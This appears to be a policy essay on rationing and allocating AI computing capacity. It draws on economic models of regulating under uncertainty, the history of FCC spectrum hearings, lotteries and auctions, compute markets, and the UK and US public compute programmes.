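An official who wants to reduce some use of computing can cap GPU-hours, or charge a fee for each one and let users decide how many to buy. If the official knew exactly what users gain, either method could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does less damage when the official has to guess.

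Let b be the rate at which the benefit of one more GPU-hour falls as total use grows, and h the rate at which the harm from one more hour rises. If the official misjudges the benefits, a cap holds use at the wrong level, while a fee lets use drift too far in response. When both rates are constant,

loss from the fee ÷ loss from the cap = (h/b)².

The fee does nine times as much damage as the cap if harm rises three times as steeply as benefit falls, and a ninth as much if harm rises a third as steeply. A cap is therefore better when harm climbs sharply beyond some point, and a fee is better when each extra hour adds about the same harm.

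The danger from a training run may rise steeply with the size of the cluster, which favours a cap on linked chips. Automated spam probably does about the same harm per hour of computing, which favours a fee. But nobody has measured how steeply harm rises with computing use in either case, and the volatile rental market makes the effect of a fee hard to predict. A charge of $1 an hour would have added 36% to the rental price of a Blackwell chip in February 2026 and 25% in April. An auction combines the two methods, since officials fix the quantity and bidders set the price.

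### A two-period example

Take one unit of compute that yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that its use is harmful, in which case it costs 5 in the second period. The official weighs both periods equally and cares only about the average result. Releasing the unit irrevocably is worth

2 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.75.

Now suppose that, whatever the official does, it becomes known before the second period whether the unit is safe. An official who waits gets nothing in the first period, then releases the unit if it is safe, which is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. At this probability, releasing now and waiting are worth the same. If harm were more likely, waiting would be better.

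Waiting has value here only because the official learns in the meantime. Without learning, an official who waited would face an average result of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 in the second period, so would refuse and end with 0. The whole 0.75 is therefore option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

A grant that the official can withdraw at a cost of 1 does better than either:

1 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.5.

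The official gets the first benefit and bears the cost of withdrawal, c, only if the use proves harmful, so the grant is worth 1.75 − 0.25c. When c reaches 4, the option to withdraw no longer has an advantage, because leaving a harmful use running also has a net cost of 4. The withdrawal cost is Collingridge's control cost, and an expiry date can lower it by making the grant end unless somebody renews it.

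The first version flatters release, because harm arrives only after the official has had time to act. Let harm strike in both periods instead, and let only use reveal it. Waiting now teaches nothing and is worth 0. Full revocable release loses 0.25 on average in the first period and gains 0.5 in the second, for a total of 0.25. A revocable trial on a tenth of the capacity loses only 0.025 in the first period. If the trial shows that the use is safe, the official releases everything, and if not, withdrawing the tenth costs 0.1:

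−0.025 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| Choice | Harm only in period two, truth emerges anyway | Harm in both periods, only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Waiting | 0.75 | 0 |
| Full revocable release | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Revocable trial on a tenth | 0.825 | 0.70 |

In the first version a trial is pointless, since the information arrives without it. In the second it is by far the best choice, but only if a small trial is certain to expose the harm. Suppose a trial exposes the harm with probability q, and the official releases everything after a clean result. The trial is then worth 0.975q − 0.275, which beats waiting if q is above about 28% and full release if q is above about 54%.

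The example also assumes that a tenth of the capacity does a tenth of the damage. If a tenth can do the full damage of 5, the trial is worth −0.425 and waiting is better. The automated break-ins in AISI's December tests needed so little compute that a small trial offers little protection against them. Trials suit harm that grows with the volume of use or needs a large cluster.

Withdrawal must also end the harm. Once a dangerous model has leaked, a revocable grant is worth no more than an irrevocable one.

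### How fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about speed, largely because they rest on different assumptions about where information comes from. Neither model deals with chips, but the choice between releasing them now and later is similar.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They make the damage proportional to the technology's quality, reasoning that more capable AI does more harm in the wrong hands.

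Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. As long as nothing bad happens, the belief falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Only time enters this equation. Society learns equally fast whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. In the simplest case, where both technologies are equally good at the start, a sector should switch when

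Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back, and δ is the damage relative to output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance of getting trapped in a disaster, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

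In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, the expected wait for one is 20 years, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because damage grows along with quality. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss is worth 71 times its current yearly size at the lower growth rate and 500 times at the higher. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth has the opposite effect when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

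Both of these multi-decade figures depend on slow learning, and the longer one also depends heavily on a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate, so neither should be read as a forecast. Under the equation for μ, five years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 16%, and by then many companies would have written off their chips. If the expected wait were two years, the same five years would lower the probability to 2%.

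Acemoglu and Lensman also compare taxes with limits. Companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax that differs by sector can fully correct this. A uniform tax slows everyone but cannot change who goes first, which matters if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. They therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date. Combining the sandbox with a uniform tax works better than using either alone. A flat fee per GPU-hour would have the same weakness as the uniform tax, and a sandbox for compute would require cloud providers to distinguish between uses.

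In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption that society learns about harms simply as time passes. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this equals the share of the economy that adopts it, rising from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

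His results compare the best rate of adoption in the first period with the best rate if nobody could learn anything. In the table, an optimist expects the technology to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects it to do more harm than good.

| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
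| Through tests or time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

When adoption is reversible and harm can be discovered only through use, even a moderate pessimist should accept an expected loss at first to learn about the harm. Gans finds that in this case the planner should adopt the technology everywhere or not at all.

Gans's rule makes small trials less valuable in the two-period example. A trial on a tenth of the capacity has only a 10% chance of exposing the harm if it exists. A clean result lowers the probability of harm from 25% to about 23%, but the official would release the rest only if it were 20% or less. The trial's value falls from 0.70 to about −0.04, and full revocable release becomes the best choice. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. That advice makes sense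 if a well-designed experiment reveals more than its share of the economy would suggest, because somebody chooses the setting and watches closely.

Evidence about compute partly supports each model. AISI learned what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a company network without letting anyone attack a real one, so tests do reveal dangerous abilities. They reveal much less about how often people will use those abilities. Gans similarly argues that lab tests work well for drugs and building materials but poorly where the harm depends on how people respond.

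A government won't automatically learn about the harm from either wide use or delay. Wide use could cause harm for years if nobody traces the harm to its source. A government that postpones release but pays for no tests may know no more at the end of the delay than it did at the start.

### Preparing instead of withholding

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums on the ability to regulate later. It recommends that developers report to government on their most advanced models, that independent auditors check those reports, and that the law protect employees who disclose dangers. It also recommends that agencies hire more experts than they currently need, test models, and help laboratories guard against theft. It argues that most of this would barely slow innovation. For example, a reporting rule that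 the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

They would start now because an agency needs years to recruit staff and set up secure testing. They also want rules that officials can revise quickly. A 2024 California bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another act to change the figure. One alternative is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a stated event occurs. An if-then rule for compute could release the next instalment of chips only after a model passes a test.

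In the two-period example, these measures would lower the cost of withdrawal and raise the chance of spotting harm. Both effects make release more attractive, and neither requires withholding capacity. The proposal helps less if harm becomes permanent before the agency can act. Winter and Bullock include laboratory security on their list because they recognise part of this problem.

Their case for almost unlimited spending is weaker. They argue that a measure with even a 5% chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify its cost many times over. But many incompatible programmes could claim a 5% chance, and they compete for the same few experts. Winter and Bullock say governments already struggle to hire these experts.

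One objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can supervise it and that reporting and testing powers are hard to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government might use them against its opponents. Without those powers, however, a government may have no quick way to take back private chips.

### Objections to delay

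Delay means losing benefits, which can be large. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. They think excessive regulation kept this clean source of energy too expensive, which probably contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. AI might likewise help prevent a pandemic or a war.

In a shortage, though, another project can usually use a GPU-hour that was refused to the first. Suppose the official in the first version of the example can lend the unit to a harmless project worth 0.8 a period. Waiting is then worth 1.75, slightly more than the 1.70 from revocable release. Because an unbuilt data centre benefits no one, the objection is stronger when the decision is whether to build new capacity.

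The loss from waiting also depends on whether an agency already owns the chips. According to Nvidia figures cited in *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), each new generation comes about two years after the last and answers requests roughly five times as fast. An agency with chips in storage therefore falls behind, while one that has not yet bought any gets better machines by waiting.

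Winter and Bullock argue that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue it, so restraint may not lower the long-term risk of catastrophe. In the extreme case, a rival's use causes the full harm whatever the official does. Irrevocable release in the first version is then still worth 0.75, while waiting is worth −0.25 because it gives up a benefit without preventing any harm.

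That extreme case requires the rival to have enough capacity to do the whole harm alone. China has far less AI compute than the United States, so it could not easily replace a large amount that American officials held back, but it could easily find enough for an automated break-in. Some harm also adds up, so two careless users do more damage than one. A rival that goes first may also suffer the harm itself and reveal the danger to others, unless it can hide the results. Collingridge saw competition between firms or states as part of the problem, because competitors race along one path and stop looking for others.

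Withholding capacity for years also risks it all coming into use at once, which AI researchers call an overhang. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a two-year pause in training, developers would resume with nearly seven times as much. Society would then have to adjust to two years of progress in a few months.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technical progress for overhang. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as war shifted industry to other work. It rose very quickly after a jet-powered car first broke it in 1963, but did not quite return to its earlier trend. AI Impacts suggests that investors and skilled workers leave a field during a ban, and that hardware improves more slowly when a major customer stops buying.

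Bans also tend to outlast their purpose. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. By Arrow and Fisher's logic, officials should hesitate to impose a ban that is hard to repeal.

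This history is only moderately reassuring about compute. It concerns progress across whole technologies, whereas an agency with 1,000 idle chips could switch them all on in one morning. The agency could avoid most of the shock by releasing them in stages.

The last difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. The 25% in the example is invented, and Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Winter and Bullock see no scientific way to decide whether the benefits of very powerful AI exceed its risks, so they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Advocates of the strict precautionary principle presume the opposite. Past technologies are weak evidence for either side if very powerful AI is truly new.

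An official may still be able to choose without knowing the exact probability of harm. In the second version of the example, where the trial is certain to expose harm, the trial is the best option for any probability between about 17% and 69%. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on the trial. But the range depends on the size of the harm. If a harmful use causes a loss of 50 a period instead of 5, the trial is worse than waiting at any probability above about 18%.

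## Hearings, lotteries and auctions

After deciding how much capacity to release, an agency has to choose who gets it. The FCC has used hearings, lotteries and auctions to choose among companies that wanted the same radio licence. Computer users have also auctioned time on shared machines since the 1960s, on a smaller scale.

### Comparative hearings

The Radio Act of 1927 required regulators to grant licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". When several applicants wanted the same licence, the FCC held a comparative hearing. Each applicant argued that it would serve the public best, other interested parties could submit evidence for or against it, and the commission picked a winner. According to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, the standard meant different things for different services. A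 broadcaster might have to meet programming norms, while a mobile phone company might have to show that it could build a network quickly.

The standard could rule out bad applicants but was little help in ranking good ones. Critics complained that the commission chose between good applicants based on trivial differences or political favouritism. According to a paper published by the FCC, applicants spent heavily on lawyers, engineers and lobbying to improve their chances, and little of this spending benefited anyone else.

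Hearings took 720 days on average, according to figures the FCC (1999) gave Congress. But Petro's *A New Trial for Solomon* describes contests for new radio stations that lasted more than ten years, during which one applicant died, another divorced and a field of 16 shrank to three.

Politicians had a reason to keep such a slow method. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes a bargain in which broadcasters got free licences in return for public-interest commitments. The US Constitution limits direct control over what stations broadcast, but choosing licensees gave regulators indirect influence, which they would have lost by selling licences to the highest bidder.

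Despite their faults, hearings were the only one of the three methods in which officials compared what applicants meant to do. This comparison matters more for computing capacity, because the harm depends on how the capacity is used.

### Licence lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC had to license two mobile phone companies in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the 30 largest markets, which took more than two years. Congress had authorised lotteries in 1981 but refused to allow auctions, so between 1984 and 1989 the FCC drew lots for the remaining 1,408 licences.

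The Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* describes the FCC's lottery procedure. The FCC announced an application period, rejected unqualified applications and drew a winner at random from the rest. Each US citizen could enter once per market, and applicants had to show they had the money and expertise to run a phone network. Firms known as application mills soon sold ready-made engineering plans and financial documents to people without the money or expertise.

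The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 284 for each licence. Hazlett estimates the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. At $2,000 an application and odds of 1 in 284, applying was still profitable on average for any licence that would resell for more than $568,000, and some winners made tens of millions of dollars.

Lotteries took 412 days on average, which was faster than hearings, but the volume of paperwork used up much of the time and money that the FCC had hoped to save. Many winners quickly sold their licences to companies that wanted to run a network. Companies therefore still bid against each other for licences, but the money went to speculators who had won the lottery instead of to the Treasury.

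A lottery for computing time could avoid much of this by requiring winners to use the time themselves, since people with no use for it would have little reason to enter. But a random draw gives a dangerous applicant the same chance as a harmless one, so any protection has to come from checking applicants beforehand. The FCC's check is not a promising precedent, since the application mills got past it with standard documents.

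### Coase's case for selling rights

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a student at the University of Chicago, proposed auctioning radio frequencies. The economist Ronald Coase developed the idea in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Supporters of government control usually argued that frequencies were scarce and that stations had drowned one another out in the 1920s. Coase replied that nearly everything of value is scarce, and that people normally allocate scarce things by buying and selling them. He blamed the interference on the fact that nobody had held a clear right to a frequency.

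He thought a government should not try to minimise interference, because preventing it also has a cost. Suppose one station's signal costs its neighbour $30,000 a year in lost advertising, and a filter that would stop this costs $10,000. The first station will buy the filter if the neighbour has a right to clear reception, and the neighbour will buy it if the first station has a right to transmit as it likes. If the filter cost $50,000, neither would buy it, because putting up with the interference would be cheaper. Once the law has settled who holds the right, the two stations can bargain to reach the best arrangement.

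Opponents replied that some users could never compete on price. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, had argued against Herzel that police forces and other non-commercial services should not have to bid against broadcasters. Coase saw no difficulty in making them bid, because the police already pay market prices for cars and labour, and a government that wants them to have more radio capacity can give them the money.

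Other objections to auctions are harder to answer. Bazelon and colleagues point out that amateur radio operators and owners of garage-door openers would struggle to organise a joint bid, however much they collectively valued the frequencies. Critics also feared that rich companies would buy up licences to keep rivals out.

Coase accepted that bargaining fails when many people are affected, as with smoke from a factory, and that general regulations may then work better. This exception covers much of the potential harm from AI. For example, a hospital cannot negotiate today with an unknown attacker who might use AI to break into its computers next year.

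### Auctions from 1994

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, partly to reduce the budget deficit. The first one, for ten national paging licences, opened on July 25, 1994 and raised $617 million in five days. Ordinary radio and television licences were exempt until rules published in the Federal Register (1998) extended auctions to nearly all competing applications for new licences.

The FCC's plan for a sale in 2000 shows the steps:

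1. By March 24, applicants file a short form that names their owners and the markets they want.
2. By April 10, they correct any errors and pay a deposit, which limits how many licences they can bid for at once.
3. After a practice auction, bidding opens on April 25 and runs for about six weeks.
4. By June 21, winners bring their deposit up to 20% of their bids and file a full application.
5. Others have at least five days to object before the FCC grants the licences.

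Auctions took an average of 233 days from application to award, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. That figure leaves out most of the work of writing the rules. The full process, from the first draft of the rules to payment, normally took a year and a half to two years. The three averages also cover different services in different decades, so they are not a controlled comparison, but the gap between 720 days and 233 is too wide to dismiss.

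Auctions were cheap to run. The FCC spent $49 million on them up to 1996, perhaps half of it on reusable design and equipment, and by early 1997 winners had bid more than $20 billion. Only 30 companies applied for the first large batch of mobile phone licences, whereas an earlier lottery for 30 licences had drawn more than 5,000 applications. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that auctions had done little or no harm to consumer prices, competition or the building of networks. The FCC has since held 100 auctions, which raised over $233 billion, according to the R Street Institute.

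### Two licences and three bidders

Many of the phone licences were worth more together than apart, since a company with neighbouring areas can spread its costs and avoid interference at the border. If the FCC had sold them one after another, a bidder who needed two would have had to bid on the first without knowing whether it would get the second. The FCC therefore opened bidding on all the licences in a sale at once and took bids in rounds until nobody raised a bid on any licence. Economists call this a simultaneous ascending auction.

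In a hypothetical auction, three companies bid for two licences, North and South. Atlas values each licence at $30 million alone but the pair at $95 million. Birch wants only North and values it at $35 million, and Cedar wants only South and values it at $40 million. Each new bid must be at least $5 million above the last.

| Round | Highest bid for North | Highest bid for South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch, $25 million | Cedar, $25 million |
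| 2 | Atlas, $30 million | Atlas, $30 million |
| 3 | Birch, $35 million | Cedar, $35 million |
| 4 | Atlas, $40 million | Atlas, $40 million |
| 5 | No new bid | No new bid |

Atlas pays $80 million for a pair of licences worth $95 million to it. They would have been worth only $75 million to Birch and Cedar combined, so the auction has put them to their most valuable use. In a sequential sale, a cautious Atlas might have stopped bidding for North at $30 million, and both licences would then have gone to the companies that valued them less.

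The method can also pick the wrong winner. Suppose Cedar values South at $62 million. Birch and Cedar together would then get $97 million of value, more than the $95 million that the pair is worth to Atlas, so they ought to win. After round 4, Cedar raises its bid for South to $45 million, Atlas bids $50 million and Cedar bids $55 million. If Atlas stops, it gets only North, and loses $10 million because it has bid $40 million for something worth $30 million to it alone. If it bids $60 million for South, Cedar drops out and Atlas pays $100 million for the pair, losing $5 million. Atlas therefore bids $60 million and wins both, because that is the smaller loss.

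This assumes that Atlas cannot withdraw its bid for North. The FCC did allow withdrawals, but charged for them. The Commerce Department wanted a more complicated auction in which a company could bid for a package and get all of it or nothing. The FCC at first rejected this because it feared the auction would break down.

The same problem is worse for computing capacity, because a company that needs 10,000 linked chips for a training run may have little use for 4,000. An agency that auctioned chips in small lots would probably have to accept package bids.

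### Who won and how bidders gamed the rules

In the FCC's first big sale of mobile phone licences, the A and B block auction, three large groups won enough licences to offer nearly national service. In 42 of 48 areas, the prices of the two equivalent licences ended within one bidding step of each other, which suggests that bidders had moved to whichever was cheaper. Bazelon and colleagues judge that the auctions mostly gave licences to the right companies, but they admit that the evidence is indirect, since companies do not reveal what a licence is worth to them.

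Congress also wanted small businesses, rural phone companies and firms owned by women or minorities to win licences. By one count, cited by RCR Wireless, they made up 484 of the 608 winners. The FCC had reserved a set of licences, the C block, for such bidders. It gave them a 25% discount and let them pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six.

Under these terms, companies with up to $125 million in yearly revenue qualified as small businesses, and large firms could supply as much as 85% of their capital. NextWave, the biggest winner, bid $4.6 billion with backing from Qualcomm and Sony, among others. Rivals complained that such bidders were fronts for larger companies.

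The payment terms also encouraged gambling. A company could make a high bid, put down 10% and hope that licences would rise in value before the rest fell due. If their value did not rise, it could default and leave lenders or the government with much of the loss. One bidder defaulted on $874 million almost immediately, and the second-largest winner was in bankruptcy proceedings by the spring of 1997.

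Prices in the three mobile phone sales varied widely, though the licences allowed similar services. The middle column gives the quantity of licences that bidders had paid deposits to compete for, as a multiple of the quantity on sale.

| Sale | Bidding capacity per licence on sale | Average price per person per megahertz |
|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks | 1.9 | $0.51 |
| C block | 6.7 | $1.35 |
| D, E and F blocks | 1.7 | $0.33 |

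Adjusted for the easy credit, the C block price falls to between $0.80 and $1.10. The C block sale also came later, when companies expected more from mobile phones. So even an auction price depends on who may bid and on what terms, as well as on the value of what is being sold.

### Auctions for computer time

Users of a shared computer at Harvard University were bidding for time on it decades before the FCC held its first auction. In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described how they paid in an artificial currency called yen. Each user's allotment of yen reflected the importance of their project. Users bid for particular hours on a posted schedule, and anyone could displace a bid by offering more. Users could not commit more yen than they held, but they got their yen back once they had used the time.

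Prices rose for popular hours and fell for unpopular ones, so a user with few yen could still get time when demand was low. Sutherland reported that the scheme avoided the monthly swings in use that were common where people had a fixed monthly budget of hours. The yen had no value outside the computer room, so personal wealth gave nobody an advantage. The auction settled only who used the machine when, so somebody still had to judge which projects mattered most.

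Google tried a larger version internally. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes an experimental market in which engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and storage in particular data centres. Each team stated the most it would pay for a whole bundle, so it would not end up with processors and no memory.

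A program then simulated an auction. It started from reserve prices, which were higher in crowded data centres, and added up what the teams would buy at those prices. It raised the price wherever demand exceeded supply, and repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply anywhere. All winners paid the same price for the same resource. In the early results, teams moved from crowded data centres to emptier ones, and shortages and surpluses shrank. Some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were, because rewriting their software to run elsewhere would have cost more.

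Harvard and Google could ignore harm to outsiders in the bidding because each employed or supervised all its users and could forbid a project. Anyone who sells computing time to strangers has much less control.

Some companies now trade GPU time on an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The San Francisco Compute Company, a start-up, built such a market for GPU clusters. A buyer states how many chips it wants, for which hours and at what maximum price. Suppose a cloud provider offers 64 chips for 24 hours at $2.60 per chip-hour. A buyer willing to pay up to $2.90 for 32 of them pays the $2.60 asking price, or about $2,000 for 768 GPU-hours. A buyer who bids $2.40 has to wait until the provider lowers its price. If the first buyer's plans change, it may be able to resell its hours.

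An order book suits short jobs and spare capacity. It works less well for big training runs, which need linked chips in one place. A bid also contains no information about what the buyer will compute.

### Harm and benefit that bids leave out

A company bids according to what it expects to earn. If v is the value of a use to the bidder, b the benefit to everyone else and h the expected harm to everyone else, then

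value to society = v + b − h,

but the bid depends only on v. Economists call b and h externalities.

Suppose two companies want the same 1,000 GPU-hours. The first would pay up to $5,000 for a project expected to cause $3,000 of harm to outsiders. The second would pay up to $4,000 for a harmless project. An auction gives the time to the first company, although society would gain $2,000 from its project and $4,000 from the second company's.

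Bids for radio licences have the same flaw, but the FCC had dealt with most of the harm before bidding began by setting technical limits in each licence. Bazelon and colleagues conclude that decisions made before an auction, such as how to divide up the frequencies, affect efficiency more than the type of auction does. A block of GPU-hours comes with no such limits, so the success of spectrum auctions is weak evidence that auctions of compute would work as well.

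Making companies pay for damage after the fact would help only up to a point. An expected harm of $3,000 could mean a one-in-a-million chance of a $3 billion disaster, and a company worth $50 million could not pay for that. It would therefore bid as though most of the risk did not exist, much as C block bidders could gamble because others would bear part of the loss. An auction also tends to favour optimists, including those who underestimate the danger of their own projects.

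Bids also understate benefits that are spread over so many people that no single bidder can collect them. ICLE, which generally favours auctions for exclusive licences, gives weather satellites and open Wi-Fi as examples.

Litowitz and colleagues make a related argument about AI, starting from a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow: buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. They conclude that markets favour uses whose value is known in advance, such as routine commercial work, over research whose value is uncertain but might be enormous. Someone who asks how bacteria resist antibiotics, for example, may earn nothing from the answer, while a better-placed advertisement brings in money at once.

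Their examples are persuasive, but uncertainty may not be the main reason markets neglect such research. Investors fund very uncertain projects, such as training a new model, when they expect to own the result. Antibiotic research is underfunded largely because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the researcher. A market may therefore fund a risky attempt to build a more powerful model and neglect an equally uncertain study of its dangers, because the developer can sell the model but can't easily charge everyone the study protects.

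Litowitz and colleagues also see faults in the alternatives. AI companies already ration access through prices, usage limits and terms of service, but they answer to shareholders. The paper recommends regulating chip supply somewhat like a utility, leaving the sale of tokens mostly to competition, and providing public capacity for questions of high social value. These measures would correct some of the bias against public benefits but provide no way to price an unknown harm.

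### What a surcharge or an eligibility rule could repair

In the example of the two companies, a surcharge of $3 an hour on the first would cut its highest bid from $5,000 to $2,000, and the second would win. Any surcharge above $1 an hour would change the winner, so the official only has to be confident that the expected harm exceeds $1,000.

A flat surcharge, like any uniform tax, would not change the order of the bids. If both companies paid an extra $1 an hour, the first would still outbid the second, $4,000 to $3,000. When the quantity on sale is fixed, such a charge mainly moves money from the seller to the government.

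To charge different rates for different uses, a cloud provider would have to know what each buyer is doing, which it can often only guess. Resale makes this harder, because a buyer that qualifies for a low rate can sell its hours to one that does not. The FCC also varied prices by buyer when it gave small businesses discounts, and companies quickly rearranged their ownership to qualify.

A surcharge is also a poor defence when a small amount of computing can do great damage. AISI's December tests suggested that an automated break-in might need only about 41 GPU-hours. A surcharge of $3 an hour would add $123 to the attacker's bill. The surcharge would have to be about $24,000 an hour to match $1 million in damage, and no honest customer in the same category could pay that.

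An eligibility rule makes more sense for such uses, since it can exclude a bidder at any price. The FCC used one in the A and B block sale. It limited how much spectrum one company could hold, which kept existing mobile phone companies from bidding for large licences in their own areas. The rule reduced competition in the auction, and probably revenue, but it brought new competitors into the phone market. An agency selling computing time could admit only buyers who prove their identity and meet a security standard.

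Such a check can be quick, because officials only have to decide whether each applicant passes, not rank them. The FCC's plan for the 2000 sale allowed one week to review the short forms, but that review mostly concerned ownership and paperwork. Checking whether a buyer's project is dangerous would take longer, and officials who don't know what a dangerous project looks like would face the same difficulty as in a hearing.

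## How governments award public computing time and data-centre permits

Governments that give away computing time mostly use merit review, in which officials or experts judge written applications against published criteria. Merit review resembles the FCC's comparative hearings, but applicants submit only a few pages and usually hear back within weeks or months. Officials who approve private data centres look mainly at land and electricity.

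### Applying for time in the UK

The British government's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers open to researchers and companies. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage of AIRR cost £250 million and that the government has pledged more than £1 billion to expand AIRR.

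Beginners and people with small tests to run use the Gateway route. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, last updated its rules in October 2026. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five chips busy around the clock. An application goes through these steps:

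1. A researcher at a UK university, company or other eligible organisation applies. The project leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and may submit several separate applications.
2. The applicant fills in an online form about the project, the machine and the team, and uploads answers to a set of assessment questions. Assessors score only those answers.
3. An official gives the application a "light touch" review. The official considers whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and for whom, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities.
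4. Officials sort the applications into three tiers. Every two weeks they share out the available time, starting with the top tier and favouring people who have never used AIRR. If there are more good applications than hours, they can draw lots.
5. Winners should get access about a month after applying.

In this lottery, officials compare the projects before drawing lots, a safeguard that the FCC's lottery lacked. Companies, but not academics, must also put in some of their own money. Computing time can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small company's feasibility study, and at most 25% of the cost of a large company's experimental development.

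Gateway users cannot postpone the start of an award, and UKRI extends projects only in exceptional circumstances. Anyone who has used more than 90% of their hours before the project ends can ask once for another 50%. The guidance has no rule about who gets leftover hours. But officials consider how busy the machines are when they decide how much to award each fortnight, so unused time can make room for later applicants.

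Small and medium companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours for three months through Rapid Access, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government's *Cloud access call* also offered them up to £400,000 of credit with commercial cloud providers, but took applications for only one week in July 2026.

Larger projects face more demanding reviews. Two experts reviewed each application to UKRI's Innovator route, which closed in January 2026. UKRI expected applicants to have used a Gateway award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until they showed that their plans were feasible and could be scaled up. Releasing computing time in stages suits cases where the harm is uncertain, but this trial tested only whether the computing would work.

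The biggest grants came from the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. It offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, for use over six or twelve months. The government kept the right to pause users' access if an urgent national need arose.

Applicants to this call judged one another's proposals under the procedure in UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2026). Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, writes comments and gives each proposal between one and five stars. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the review deadline. It arranges the reviews in separate pools so that marking down a rival cannot improve the reviewer's own ranking. Officials do not have to recruit a panel, but applicants may have to judge work outside their own field.

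### Applying for time in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines time on government-funded supercomputers with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. By then the pilot had supported over 800 research projects.

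ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a government computing centre near Chicago, is open to applicants from universities, nonprofits and public agencies, and from start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Everyone on the project must work in the United States, but foreign citizens can use most of the machines.

The application is a three-page proposal. In *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026), Dahan, Michael and colleagues explain that it should describe the goal, the computing required, the technical support needed and the team. At least two reviewers judge it on six criteria:

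- fit with NAIRR's research priorities
- readiness to start and make progress
- technical feasibility
- need for NAIRR's resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- the estimate of computing required

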